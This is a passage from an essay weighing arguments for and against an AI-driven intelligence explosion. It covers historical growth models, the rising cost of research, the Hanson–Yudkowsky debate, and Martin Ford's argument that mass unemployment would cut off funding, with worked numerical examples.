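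Hanson tested his models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and predicting growth over the following century. Output grew 37-fold. The sum of four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth, but his preferred model predicted only 22-fold and put the midpoint of the industrial transition around 2060. He concluded that the models were less reliable about timing than about growth rates. The test covers a mode that had already begun by 1900, so it provides little evidence about whether the models can predict a new one.

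Growth since then has also been slower than his preferred model implies. Its formula gives a doubling time of roughly 13 years for the first two decades of this century. World output took 19 years to double after 2000, according to Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*.

### Kremer's loop between people and ideas

The economist Michael Kremer offered a more definite explanation of why growth accelerated. The model in Kremer (1993), *Population Growth and Technological Change*, has three steps:

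1. Any number of people can use an idea at once. If each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, a population ten times as large improves technology ten times as fast.
2. For most of history, people lived near subsistence. Better technology therefore supported more people instead of making each person richer.
3. The growth rate of the population is therefore proportional to its size. In symbols, dP/dt = kP<sup>2</sup>, where P is population and k is a constant.

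In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation to 2,000 years of population estimates. In the equation, each doubling of the population takes about half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's model of computers. Roodman recounts that they predicted population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

Kremer found that population growth over most of history matched his prediction. He also compared societies that had no contact and so could not share technology. Those that began with more people had faster technological progress and population growth. This comparison is better evidence than a curve through world totals because it tests the proposed cause. However, few societies were isolated for long enough to compare.

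The loop broke in the second half of the twentieth century, when people became richer but had fewer children. Roodman reports that the world average fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Until 1960, the economy's shrinking doubling time had pointed to infinite growth in the early twenty-first century, which is why Slate Star Codex's essay is titled *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*.

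### Extending the loop to the whole economy

Roodman applied a more general version of the equation to world output. In his model, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy raised to a power B. Growth is exponential if B is 0 and singular if B is above 0. In Kremer's equation, B is 1. Roodman also allowed for random shocks, such as an epidemic that delays an invention, and for the gradual loss of productive capacity.

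Using data since 10,000 BCE, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, which means that each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46 per cent, leaving aside shocks and losses. His preferred estimate gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output. Other choices of data from the same series give dates from 2041 to 2060. He doesn't expect infinite output, which would violate the laws of physics. He also found that growth since 1960 has fallen further and further behind the model's predictions, a clear sign that the model was missing something.

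The ancient data are a bigger problem. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Hanson used early output figures that the economic historian Bradford DeLong had derived from population estimates, so they are not independent evidence. Garfinkel concluded that a single transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration.

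The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in the discussion of Garfinkel's essay. He pointed out that if the population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But he conceded that the argument depends on the estimate for the year 1. If the population only doubled over the following 1,500 years, the same rate would have multiplied it about 100 times over the earlier period, which is much more plausible. He still preferred continuous acceleration with random variation, because it needs fewer adjustable numbers than a series of separate exponentials.

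A third pattern is possible. Philippon (2023) argues in *Additive Growth* that productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) rises by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage, and that this amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. If he is right, percentage growth slows between these increases, and history shows occasional jumps but no smooth acceleration.

Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes, but he doubts that this makes a singularity less likely. If each new growth mode arrives sooner and grows faster than the last, as Hanson's pattern suggests, the economy could double in seconds in the growth mode after next. Continuing the pattern would still lead to a singularity, unless physical limits stopped it.

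None of these models can supply a reliable date, but the historical record undermines the assumption that growth must stay near its recent rate. Even Garfinkel is confident that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, and Roodman points out that standard economic models produce steady growth only when economists assume it. Another acceleration would still need a cause. Rising output no longer reliably produces more people, as Kremer's loop requires, but a richer economy could build more machines, and the loop would start again if those machines produced ideas. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of a large increase in output. The historical argument therefore depends on machines that can do research, although they would not have to redesign themselves.

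## The argument that progress gets harder as it goes

A record of accelerating progress doesn't show how much work each advance took. Economists who have measured this effort find that in many fields, people kept up a steady pace only by putting in more and more work. If AI research becomes harder in the same way, each generation of machines will be harder for the previous one to design, and the explosion that Good predicted could fizzle out.

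### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made an early version of this argument in 2011, in a magazine article disputing Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity by 2045. According to the outline in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI would need new software as well as fast hardware. That software could come from understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch.

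They expected none of the three routes to succeed by 2045. Brain science advances irregularly, and each discovery reveals further complications. A scan of a brain is of little use to anyone who doesn't know how its parts behave. They thought AI research was also far from its goal and not speeding up. They called the underlying problem the "complexity brake". In a passage reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*, a page of reading notes, they argued that the more deeply people study a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become.

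Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that month. He argued that the brain's design cannot contain more information than the genome, and that much of the brain's apparent complexity must therefore be repetition. He put the genome at about 50 million bytes after compression, with roughly half concerning the brain. He also cited a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a thousandfold improvement and better algorithms for a further 43,000-fold.

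The genome argument limits how much there is to discover, but not how long discovery takes, since a short program can be very hard to find. The planning problem is a single case, and an unusually favourable one. But Allen and Greaves had even less evidence. AI Impacts points out that they gave no measured rates of progress, and nobody can tell without them whether slow research will reach a distant goal by a given date. Since then, AI has advanced mainly because researchers trained larger neural networks, without a deep theory of the brain, which weakens Allen and Greaves's claim that such a theory had to come first.

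### How economists measure the difficulty of finding ideas

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, supplied the measurements that Allen and Greaves lacked. They define research productivity as the percentage growth of some output, such as crop yields, divided by the number of researchers who produced it. To count researchers, they divide research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so this count also reflects money spent on equipment. If twice as many researchers achieve the same percentage growth, research productivity has halved.

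Computer chips are their best-known example. The density of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but sustaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. The table's figures for the years in between are interpolated, assuming that the research effort grew at a constant rate of about 7 per cent a year.

| Year | Transistor density (1971 = 1) | Research effort (1971 = 1) | Years the 1971 workforce would need for the next doubling |
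|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1981 | 32 | 2 | 4 |
| 1991 | About 1,000 | 3.8 | 8 |
| 2001 | About 33,000 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 2014 | About 3 million | 18 | 36 |

By 2014, a workforce of the original size would have needed 36 years to double density, which had once taken it two. The density column alone does not show that improvement had become this much harder.

The same thing happened in farming. Between 1969 and 2009, the effort to improve corn and soybean seed rose more than twentyfold, while yields grew at a roughly steady pace. In medicine, Bloom and his co-authors found that the research effort behind new drugs rose about ninefold from 1970 to 2014, while research productivity fell to about a fifth of its starting level. The decline can start later, as in cancer research, where productivity rose until the mid-1980s. At that point, each clinical trial was associated with more than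 eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 the figure had fallen to just over one.

Some of this decline has causes other than a shortage of ideas. Regulators demand more evidence for a new drug than they once did, and the drug has to compete with good ones already on sale. The definition of research productivity also counts percentage growth, so if a fixed team adds the same number of bushels per acre every year, its measured productivity falls even though it achieves as much as before. Philippon's finding that productivity rises by fixed amounts suggests that this is more than a technicality. Still, the decline appears in so many fields that anyone who expects AI research to escape it needs to explain why.

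El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, claims to find the same decline in AI. He reports that annual research spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. Over much of that period, the annual gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. This is weak evidence because MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains have to shrink as models approach a perfect score. Going from 80 to 90 per cent halves the number of mistakes, as does going from 90 to 95, but the second gain is half as many points.

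### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) presents the most developed philosophical argument against the hypothesis. He grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude above the human level.

Thorstad begins with the burden of proof. He argues that claims of such extreme growth start out very improbable, so showing that the growth is physically possible is not enough. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. How improbable the claim is depends on the version of the hypothesis. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a defence against recent philosophical critics, defines the singularity as a period of rapid technological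 progress after AI systems become able to contribute to AI research. This is a much weaker claim, so its burden of proof is lighter.

Thorstad then compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish are caught first, and those that remain are warier and live deeper. Replacing human researchers with machines doesn't help, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them. Even a mild decline in research productivity adds up over many rounds of self-improvement. If it fell by 5 per cent each round, it would be at about 8 per cent of its original level after fifty rounds.

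Defenders reply that AI systems could increase research effort faster than the difficulty rises. Thorstad acknowledges in a footnote that diminishing research productivity concerns what a fixed amount of research achieves, and is compatible with machines supplying more of it. He also acknowledges that some models of explosive growth, including Roodman's, allow for diminishing productivity. His argument therefore shows that an explosion needs rapidly growing research effort, but not that the effort would grow too slowly.

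His third argument is about bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a ten-hour job becomes instantaneous, the job still takes an hour, so it can't be done more than ten times as fast. He expects work such as mining, building factories and generating power to be hard to speed up. But a tenfold increase in the pace of AI research would still be enormous, and researchers would have strong reasons to try to speed up the remaining tenth.

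Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models one such bottleneck. In the simulation, a researcher picks hypotheses to test, and intelligence is the chance of picking the best one available instead of guessing at random. A researcher who always picks the best one can be at most ten times as fast as one who does so a tenth of the time. The advantage is about fivefold if one hypothesis in ten is useful, and less than twofold if half are. Intelligence also does not shorten the tests. When each test takes 100 times as long, even the researcher who always picks the best hypothesis needs about 95 times as long to finish.

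The cap of ten follows from how Luuk defines intelligence. His most intelligent researcher cannot invent a quicker test, think of a hypothesis outside the pool or run a thousand tests at once. The simulation shows that better judgement has limited value when tests are slow, but a research organization of many AI systems would have other ways to save time.

Thorstad next argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware capacity. He cites a survey covering chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

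The improvements look linear partly because chess ratings are logarithmic. Thorstad invites defenders to offer a measure that rises exponentially, and the odds of beating a fixed opponent are one such measure. He could fairly answer that winning at chess is not the kind of intelligence that designs better machines. His strongest point is that defenders must say exactly what is supposed to explode, because otherwise nobody can test the hypothesis.

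Thorstad uses these arguments against Chalmers and Bostrom. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad replies that the example comes from the first years of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer.

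Bostrom assumed that a roughly constant effort had doubled the capacity of computer systems every 18 months. If so, each further unit of capability took less effort than the last, and a system that improved itself would accelerate. Thorstad objects that the effort devoted to improving chips rose eighteenfold, and concludes that improvement became harder. This is correct for each doubling of density, but Bostrom's argument depends on the effort needed for each additional *unit*. Density grew about three-million-fold while effort grew eighteenfold, so the effort per unit fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Rising effort therefore weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad thinks. The argument's weaker assumption is that intelligence rises in proportion to hardware capacity.

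### A ceiling of unknown height

Thorstad also argues that growth will run into physical constraints, as chip-making already has. Circuits overheat when engineers pack in too many transistors, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. People may find a way around each obstacle, but he expects growth to slow while they search for one.

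Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm and later the brain-research company Numenta, takes this further. He argues that if a computer could design computers faster than itself, progress would speed up for a while, but there are limits to how large and fast a computer can be. People would end up with the same machines they would have built anyway, only somewhat sooner, and there would be no singularity.

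Hawkins is right that a ceiling rules out infinite growth, though few defenders of the hypothesis expect that. The height of the ceiling above the present level matters more. Transistors are already close to their minimum width. Shrinking them tenfold in both directions, to the size of an atom, would fit a hundred times as many on a chip, which is fewer than seven doublings, or about 13 years at the old pace. But engineers can also stack circuits in layers, use less energy for each calculation, build more chips or write better algorithms, and the limits on these are much less clear.

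The human brain gives some indication of what physics allows. It runs on about 20 watts, has to fit through the birth canal and uses slow chemical signals, whereas a machine can fill a building and draw as much power as a city. It would be an odd coincidence if the limit on intelligence lay just above the human level, although nobody has shown how far above it lies. Early measurements would not settle this, because the S-curves that Modis describes look exponential until fairly near the top. Hawkins's conclusion would be reasonable if the limit were twice the human level, but if it were a thousand times that level, the approach to it could change human affairs as much as most versions of the hypothesis require.

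### Hanson and Yudkowsky on whether one system could run away

Even if the ceiling is high, one machine won't necessarily reach it before the rest of the world. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about this in 2008. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project could start small, improve itself and, perhaps within weeks, become more capable than everyone else combined. Hanson thought progress almost never works this way.

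Hanson sees what people call intelligence as largely a collection of many separate skills, tools and pieces of knowledge. Most progress comes from small improvements that spread as companies sell their products, copy their rivals and hire one another's staff. A project that tried to make every part itself would have to outdo a whole economy of trading specialists.

He illustrated this with an imaginary company that makes tools for making better tools and keeps them to itself. The nearest real example was Douglas Engelbart's laboratory. In the 1960s Engelbart set out to make his team better at inventing by giving it better computer tools, and the team produced the mouse and an early hypertext system. He was right about how useful such tools would be, but the whole computer industry benefited from them, and his laboratory never got far ahead of it.

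Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools left his team's brains unchanged, whereas an AI system could improve its own design. He also argued that a few changes to a mind can matter a great deal, since human brains are only about three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have a similar layout, yet only humans have reached the Moon. He did not expect AI projects to share improvements as easily as companies trade parts, because a component built for one design might be useless in another.

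The comparison with chimpanzees supports Hanson almost as well as it supports Yudkowsky. People reached the Moon after thousands of years of passing on what others had learned, and a single human raised alone would not have got far. In 2017, the two disagreed in the same way about AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go only by playing against itself. Within three days it was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol the year before. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a simple design from one laboratory could overtake years of accumulated human skill. Hanson replied that success at one board game is weak evidence about general intelligence, which might need a great many such tools.

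History supports Hanson, since no inventor or company has ever outgrown the rest of the world. Yudkowsky answers that no earlier invention could redesign its inventor, and past cases can't refute that. But Hanson's argument is about whether one project would get far ahead of the others, and it doesn't imply that progress would be slow. He expects the next growth mode to double the world economy in weeks, with the gains spread across many companies. An intelligence explosion could take place across a whole industry without any one system far outpacing the rest.

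### A fixed workforce and a growing one

An industry's pace of progress depends on whether its research workforce grows faster than the work gets harder. In the chip example, each doubling of density took about 14 per cent more effort than the last. A workforce that stayed at its 1971 size would have needed two years for the first doubling and nearly seven for the tenth. The actual workforce grew by about 14 per cent every two years, just enough to keep the pace steady.

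Suppose instead that the researchers had been programs running on the chips, as in Solomonoff's model, so that each doubling of density doubled the research they could do. The work would have become harder at the same rate, but the second doubling would have taken less than 14 months and the tenth less than a week. These figures leave out time for experiments and manufacturing, and they assume that doubling the number of researchers doubles their output. Diminishing returns would have slowed the programs down only if each doubling had taken more than twice as much effort as the one before. The exponent r in the equation dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup> expresses the same comparison between rising difficulty and a growing workforce.

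## The argument that mass unemployment would remove the incentive

A research workforce can grow faster than its work gets harder only while someone funds it. Martin Ford, the founder of a Silicon Valley software company, argues that the money would run out before anyone built a machine that could improve itself.

### Ford's technology paradox

Ford (2009), in *The Lights in the Tunnel*, compares the problem to a time traveller who prevents his own birth. His argument runs:

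1. Most ordinary jobs don't require the full range of human intelligence, so machines that are good at a narrow set of tasks could do them.
2. Such machines are much easier to build than the ones that enthusiasts for the singularity expect, so they will come first.
3. Most of the people they replace won't find other work, because businesses will automate the new jobs too.
4. Nearly all consumers live on wages, either their own or those of someone who supports them. Consumer spending therefore falls.
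5. Businesses that lose sales cut more jobs, and people who still have jobs save more because they fear losing them. Spending falls further.
6. The most advanced technologies would cost trillions of dollars to develop. Investors won't spend that much unless they expect a large market, so progress slows or stops.

Step 1 is plausible for many jobs. In a discussion reported by Econlib (2011), Hanson pointed out that Watson, the IBM program that won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* that year, would do badly on a different game show. Ford answered that most people don't do a different game show either. But automating some of a job's tasks is not the same as eliminating the job. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, cite an estimate that about 80 per cent of American workers have jobs that include tasks a language model could take over. That figure gives little indication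 of how many of those workers an employer could do without.

Step 2 is more doubtful than it looked in 2009. AI research relies heavily on mathematics and coding, where models learn fastest, so it might be automated before most ordinary work is. The feedback loop could then start while most people still have wages to spend.

Most economists reject step 3. When machines make one product cheaper, customers have money left for other things, and the businesses that supply those things hire more people. Ford replies that this works only while those businesses need a lot of labour. He expects a tipping point after which businesses meet extra demand by buying machines. Economists also point to the new kinds of work that technology creates. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research finding that over the past four decades automation has displaced workers faster than before, and that new work has not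 always kept pace. This makes a tipping point easier to imagine, but doesn't show that one is near.

To illustrate steps 4 and 5, Ford imagines a tunnel full of drifting lights. Each light is a consumer, and its brightness shows that person's purchasing power. Companies line the walls and compete to attract the lights. As automation spreads, average consumers' lights dim or go out, while business owners' lights grow brighter at first. Then sales fall, companies fail and the owners' lights dim too. Ford argues that a few rich customers cannot replace many ordinary ones. Someone with an hour to sell as many $50 phones as possible would do better in a room with a thousand average people than with Bill Gates and Warren Buffett.

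The decline could begin well before machines had taken most jobs, because people would anticipate it. In an ordinary recession, workers expect companies to start hiring again. If they came to believe that the jobs were gone permanently, they would save whatever they could, and Ford expects that they would save government stimulus payments too.

His precedent is the American South before the Civil War, where enslaved people did much of the work and wealth was concentrated among the planters. He argues that the planters stayed rich only because they sold cotton to Europe and the northern states, whereas the world economy has no outside customers. This evidence is weak because his picture of the South's poverty relies largely on one traveller's impressions of Virginia in 1835, and because slavery held back the region in many ways besides limiting the number of customers.

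### Hanson's reply

Hanson took Ford's ideas about machines seriously, and on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he criticized economists for ignoring the possibility that machines could do almost every job for less than it costs to keep a person alive. But he thought Ford's economics was wrong. He argued that if income goes to the owners of machines, producers can make what the owners want, and companies can innovate in luxury goods as well as mass-market goods. Extreme inequality might be unjust and cause political unrest, but it would not make the economy collapse.

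Ford answered that the owners would not stay rich, because the value of their stock depends on what investors expect companies to earn, and they would expect very little with consumer demand plunging. Hanson replied that Ford was confusing the value of capital with the income it produces. If labour and capital are the only things that earn income, and labour's share of income falls, capital's share must rise, whatever happens to stock prices.

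Hanson is right about the shares, but a larger share of a smaller total can be worth less. For example, 70 per cent of 50 is 35, which is less than 40 per cent of 100. His reply assumes that the economy keeps producing about as much as it can, which is the point in dispute. When Ford described machines going from doing 25 per cent of all jobs to doing 75 per cent within four years, Hanson conceded that a sudden and unexpected change would be disruptive but denied that production would have to fall.

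In an online comment, Ford argued that only consumption by people counts in the end. When General Motors buys materials such as steel, statisticians do not count them separately in national output, because their value is already part of the price of the car that someone buys. But when a company buys or builds lasting equipment, such as a robot or a data centre, statisticians count the spending as investment, and the suppliers get paid at once. In his book, Ford acknowledges that investment is part of national output, but he argues that businesses invest only because they expect consumers to buy something later.

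### A worked economy

A small example shows how the two positions differ. Suppose an economy with no government or foreign trade can produce 100 units a year. It pays 60 in wages and 40 in profits. Workers spend everything they earn and owners spend half, so together they buy 80 units. Companies buy the other 20 as investment.

Machines then cut the wage bill to 30 without changing how much the economy can produce. If companies still sell all 100 units, profits rise to 70 and owners spend 35. Consumers then buy 65 units, so total demand stays at 100 only if investment rises from 20 to 35. The table compares that outcome with two others.

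| | Before automation | Investment rises to 35 | Investment stays at 20 | Investment falls to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages, all spent | 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Profits | 40 | 70 | 40 | 20 |
| Owners' spending | 20 | 35 | 20 | 10 |
| Investment | 20 | 35 | 20 | 10 |
| Output sold | 100 | 100 | 70 | 50 |

If investment stays at 20, output falls to 70 and profits end up at 40, where they started, because companies together lose as much in sales as they save on wages. In Ford's spiral, companies react to falling sales by cutting investment. If they halve it, output halves and the owners are worse off than before the machines arrived.

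Hanson's outcome requires the owners to spend or invest their extra income. With investment still at 20, they could keep output at 100 by spending about 71 per cent of their income instead of half. They could also lend the extra income to companies. When people save more, interest rates usually fall, which makes more projects worth financing, and central banks can push rates down further. Lower rates don't always work quickly. After the 2008 financial crisis, US interest rates stayed close to zero for years while unemployment remained high.

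When investment rises, the economy produces as much as before and consumes less, so it has more left over for building machines. If the owners put the extra 15 units into chips, data centres and AI research, mass unemployment would speed up the work that Ford expects it to stop. A fall in consumer spending therefore establishes step 6 only if investors also lose interest in AI.

Companies might not stop investing in AI when demand falls. They would have little reason to build another phone factory if people had stopped buying phones, but a struggling company may want a machine that cuts its costs more than ever. Ford himself lists, among the signs that would support his theory, weak consumer spending that pushes investment towards labour-saving technologies such as robotics and AI. This motive would fade as companies ran out of wages to cut, but it could keep money flowing into AI for much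 of the decline.

Early industrial Britain offers a partial precedent. For several decades before the 1840s, wages rose much more slowly than output, but factory owners reinvested much of their growing profits and industrialization continued. But Britain also sold much of its cloth abroad, so Ford could fairly reply that it had outside customers, which a world economy lacks.

### When young workers can't afford to save

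*Robots Are Us*, by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, formally models a worry like Ford's, that smart machines could leave people unable to buy what the machines produce. This can happen in the model, where more supply leads over time to less demand and everyone can be worse off in the long run. An earlier summary of the paper, by Benzell and colleagues, describes machines that "undermine their customer base".

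That sounds like Ford's argument, but the mechanism is different. Production in the model requires capital and code, as The Journalist's Resource explains, and the population consists of overlapping generations. In models of this kind, people save from their wages when young and live on their savings when old. Those savings pay for the next generation's capital. If young workers earn 60 and save a third of it, while the retired spend everything they have, investment is 20. If machines then halve wages and the young still save a third, investment falls to 10. The next generation has less equipment, so it earns and saves less.

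The danger in Ford's economy is that too few people spend, while in the overlapping-generations example it is that too few save. Which danger is greater depends on who saves. In the worked economy only owners save, so moving income from workers to owners increases the funds available for investment. In the overlapping-generations example only young workers save, so the same shift reduces those funds. Very rich people save a large part of their income, so a shortage of saving seems less likely if a small group ends up owning most of the machines.

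In *Robots*, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) found that more productive robots are most likely to hurt young workers and later generations when the saving rate is low, when people readily accept automated goods in place of other goods, and when traditional capital matters more to the productivity of labour. In some versions of their model, small improvements in robots leave people worse off in the long run, but large ones leave them better off. This partly supports Ford, because it places the danger in the middle of the transition, but it also suggests that an economy that got through that stage could end up richer.

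### Why companies might automate too much

Ford's critics can ask why companies would cause a collapse they could foresee. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas answer with a model of competing companies that all understand the consequences. When a company replaces a worker with AI, it keeps all the savings. The worker then spends less, but that loss is spread across every company in the industry. If ten equal companies compete, the one that replaced the worker bears only a tenth of the loss.

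In their illustrative figures, AI does a task for 30 per cent of the worker's wage. Laid-off workers recover 30 per cent of their lost income through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half of their income on the industry's products. If the wage is 100, each layoff saves the company 70 and costs the industry 35 in sales. Suppose also that fitting AI into the work costs nothing extra for the easiest task, and that this cost rises steadily to 100 for the hardest. The model then gives these results:

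| Number of companies | Share of tasks automated | Gain in profit per original job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 6.1 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 4.6 |
| 10 | 66.5% | 1.2 |
| Very many | 70% | Almost 0 |

A monopolist stops automating at 35 per cent because it bears the whole loss of sales that automation causes. Ten competitors automate nearly twice as much and gain far less from it. They would all earn more if they agreed to stop at 35 per cent, but each would then do better by breaking the agreement, whatever the others did. More capable AI makes the problem worse, because if it lets a company produce more, each one automates further to try to take customers from its rivals, and the gains cancel out when all of them do this.

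The basic model assumes a fixed wage, a single industry, and company owners who spend nothing on that industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax several of these assumptions and still find too much automation. However, the companies they model choose only how much existing AI to use, and nobody in the model decides whether to develop the next generation.

The model therefore supports Ford only in part. It explains how sensible companies could destroy the demand they all depend on. But these companies keep buying AI long after it has begun to hurt them, and the pressure to buy is strongest where competition is fiercest. An AI developer would have eager customers through most of the decline in demand, so the incentive that Ford expects to disappear would be one of the last to go.

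### The 2028 scenario

The idea of a demand collapse reached Wall Street in February 2026. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* is written as a memo from June 2028 that looks back on an economic crisis caused by AI. Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, wrote it with the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah, and its preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the scenario, as NDTV's *Booming Profits, Rising Joblessness* describes it, AI raises productivity and profits and the economy appears to grow steadily, while layoffs push unemployment above 10 per cent. Brady (2026) sums up the question as what happens if AI is "fantastic for profits and disastrous for demand". Van Geelen and Shah call the result "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches ordinary households.

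*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal accusing the essay of ignoring the fundamentals of macroeconomics. The worked economy shows that the scenario is vulnerable because somebody has to buy the output. If wages fall and output keeps growing, owners, investors, governments or foreign customers must be buying more. Companies can pile up unsold goods for a few months, and statisticians count these as investment, but no company does so for long. Across a whole economy, booming profits and disastrous demand can therefore coexist only briefly, unless other buyers replace the workers.

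The brief period could still do a lot of damage. Households borrow on the assumption that their wages will continue, and a bank that has lent to thousands of well-paid office workers could be in trouble before lower prices or new investment made up for the lost spending. This is Ford's argument about mortgages, and Hanson's reply doesn't refute it. But it describes a financial crisis, and technological progress has continued through many of those.

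### How transfers would change the result

A government could break the spiral by giving people money to replace their wages. In the example economy, moving 10 units from owners to former workers raises consumption by 5, because the workers spend all of it and the owners would have spent half. The investment needed to keep output at 100 then falls from 35 to 30. A transfer of 30 returns consumption to its original 80 and investment to 20.

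If investment would otherwise have stayed at 20, this transfer raises output from 70 to 100. If investment would have reached 35 anyway, the transfer produces no extra output and leaves less for building machines. The remedy for Ford's problem could therefore keep technological progress going or slow it slightly, depending on whether he was right about investors.

Ford's own plan starts with taxes that recapture the wages companies save. His example is a product that costs $100 to make.

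| | Today | Automated, no new tax | Automated, with new tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | $40 | $10 | $10 |
| Existing taxes | $15 | $15 | $15 |
| New tax | $0 | $0 | $30 |
| Other costs | $45 | $35 | $35 |
| Total | $100 | $60 | $90 |

The new tax takes the $30 saved on wages but leaves the $10 saved on everything else, so companies still gain from better technology. Ford would raise the tax gradually as automation advanced. But a company that saved nothing by replacing a worker would have little reason to do it, so Ford suggests taxing businesses somewhat less and collecting the rest through a consumption tax. He also prefers a consumption tax where companies face foreign competitors that would not pay the business tax.

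He wants the government to pay people for what he calls virtual jobs rather than hand out the money equally, because he thinks people need a reason to improve their lives. People would earn more if they gained more education, did community work or made choices that were good for the environment. He also suggests paying people to read books, with software to test whether they had understood them. An independent board would set the rates, much as a central bank sets interest rates. While the economy still needed a lot of human labour, people would share the remaining jobs by working shorter hours.

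These details matter less to the paradox than the size of the payments and how quickly they could begin. Governments already replace some lost income through unemployment benefits and pensions, so spending would fall by less than wages. But Ford points out that payroll taxes fund many of these programmes and would shrink along with payrolls. He also doubts that politicians could set up a guaranteed income during a severe slump.

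Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas are less hopeful about transfers alone, because in their model a universal basic income improves living standards but does not change each company's reason to automate. They recommend a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that rivals lose when a company automates it. In the example with ten companies, a tax of 31.5 per task would reduce automation to 35 per cent. The government could spend the revenue on retraining. Benzell and colleagues favour redistribution aimed at particular generations and skill groups, and warn that blunt measures such as compulsory open-source technology could make things worse.

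All of these proposals weaken Ford's argument as an objection to the singularity, because it applies only if governments do nothing. Ford intended this limit. He thought that with the right policies, technology would bring unprecedented prosperity.

### Whether the jobs are going first

Ford's argument requires ordinary workers to lose their incomes on a large scale, and investment to fall as a result, before machines can take over AI research. In 2009 he said that if he had to bet, he would bet that the economy was already near the tipping point and that sustained growth would be hard to achieve. Unemployment in the United States instead fell from 10 per cent that October to 3.5 per cent just before the pandemic.

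That was an error of timing, which Ford had said was the most likely way he would be wrong. Hanson was more accurate in 2011, when he said that automation had been slowly displacing jobs for decades and that no surge in job losses was imminent. But he too expected automation to speed up within a century, with a large and sudden effect. Ford released his book for free after the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a powerful model could be cheap to run. In *Download my free book about how AI will automate jobs*, Ford (2025) argues that AI will become a cheap commodity and that businesses will inevitably use it to replace workers.

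Some companies say they are already replacing workers with AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. The software company Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer-support staff with AI agents. Technology companies laid off more than 100,000 people in 2025 and cited AI as a cause in over half the cases. A company's own explanation is weak evidence, because investors would rather hear about AI than about falling sales or careless hiring. Even if AI had caused all these layoffs and all the workers were American, they would amount to fewer than one in a thousand US workers.

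The Stanford researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen provided better evidence in an August 2026 update to their study of young workers. They found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. This supports Ford's prediction that automation would hit entry-level jobs for graduates especially hard. But the title of the update begins "No Widespread Displacement", and such a gap can also open because companies hire fewer beginners, without dismissing anyone.

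The gap is also too small to cause a collapse in demand. If these young workers would normally earn 2 per cent of all wages, losing 19 per cent of that would reduce total wages by less than half of one per cent. In the economy of the worked example, wages would fall from 60 to about 59.8, and investment would have to rise by only about a tenth of a unit to make up for it.

Investment in AI has risen far more than that. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects that year, 77 per cent more than the year before. Investment is therefore running ahead of displacement, the opposite of the order Ford's argument requires. Investors could still lose confidence, since much of this spending depends on sales that AI companies have yet to make. That would support Ford's argument only if sales disappointed because customers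 had lost their wages, and not merely because AI was less useful than investors had hoped.

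## Whether each improvement is large enough to produce the next

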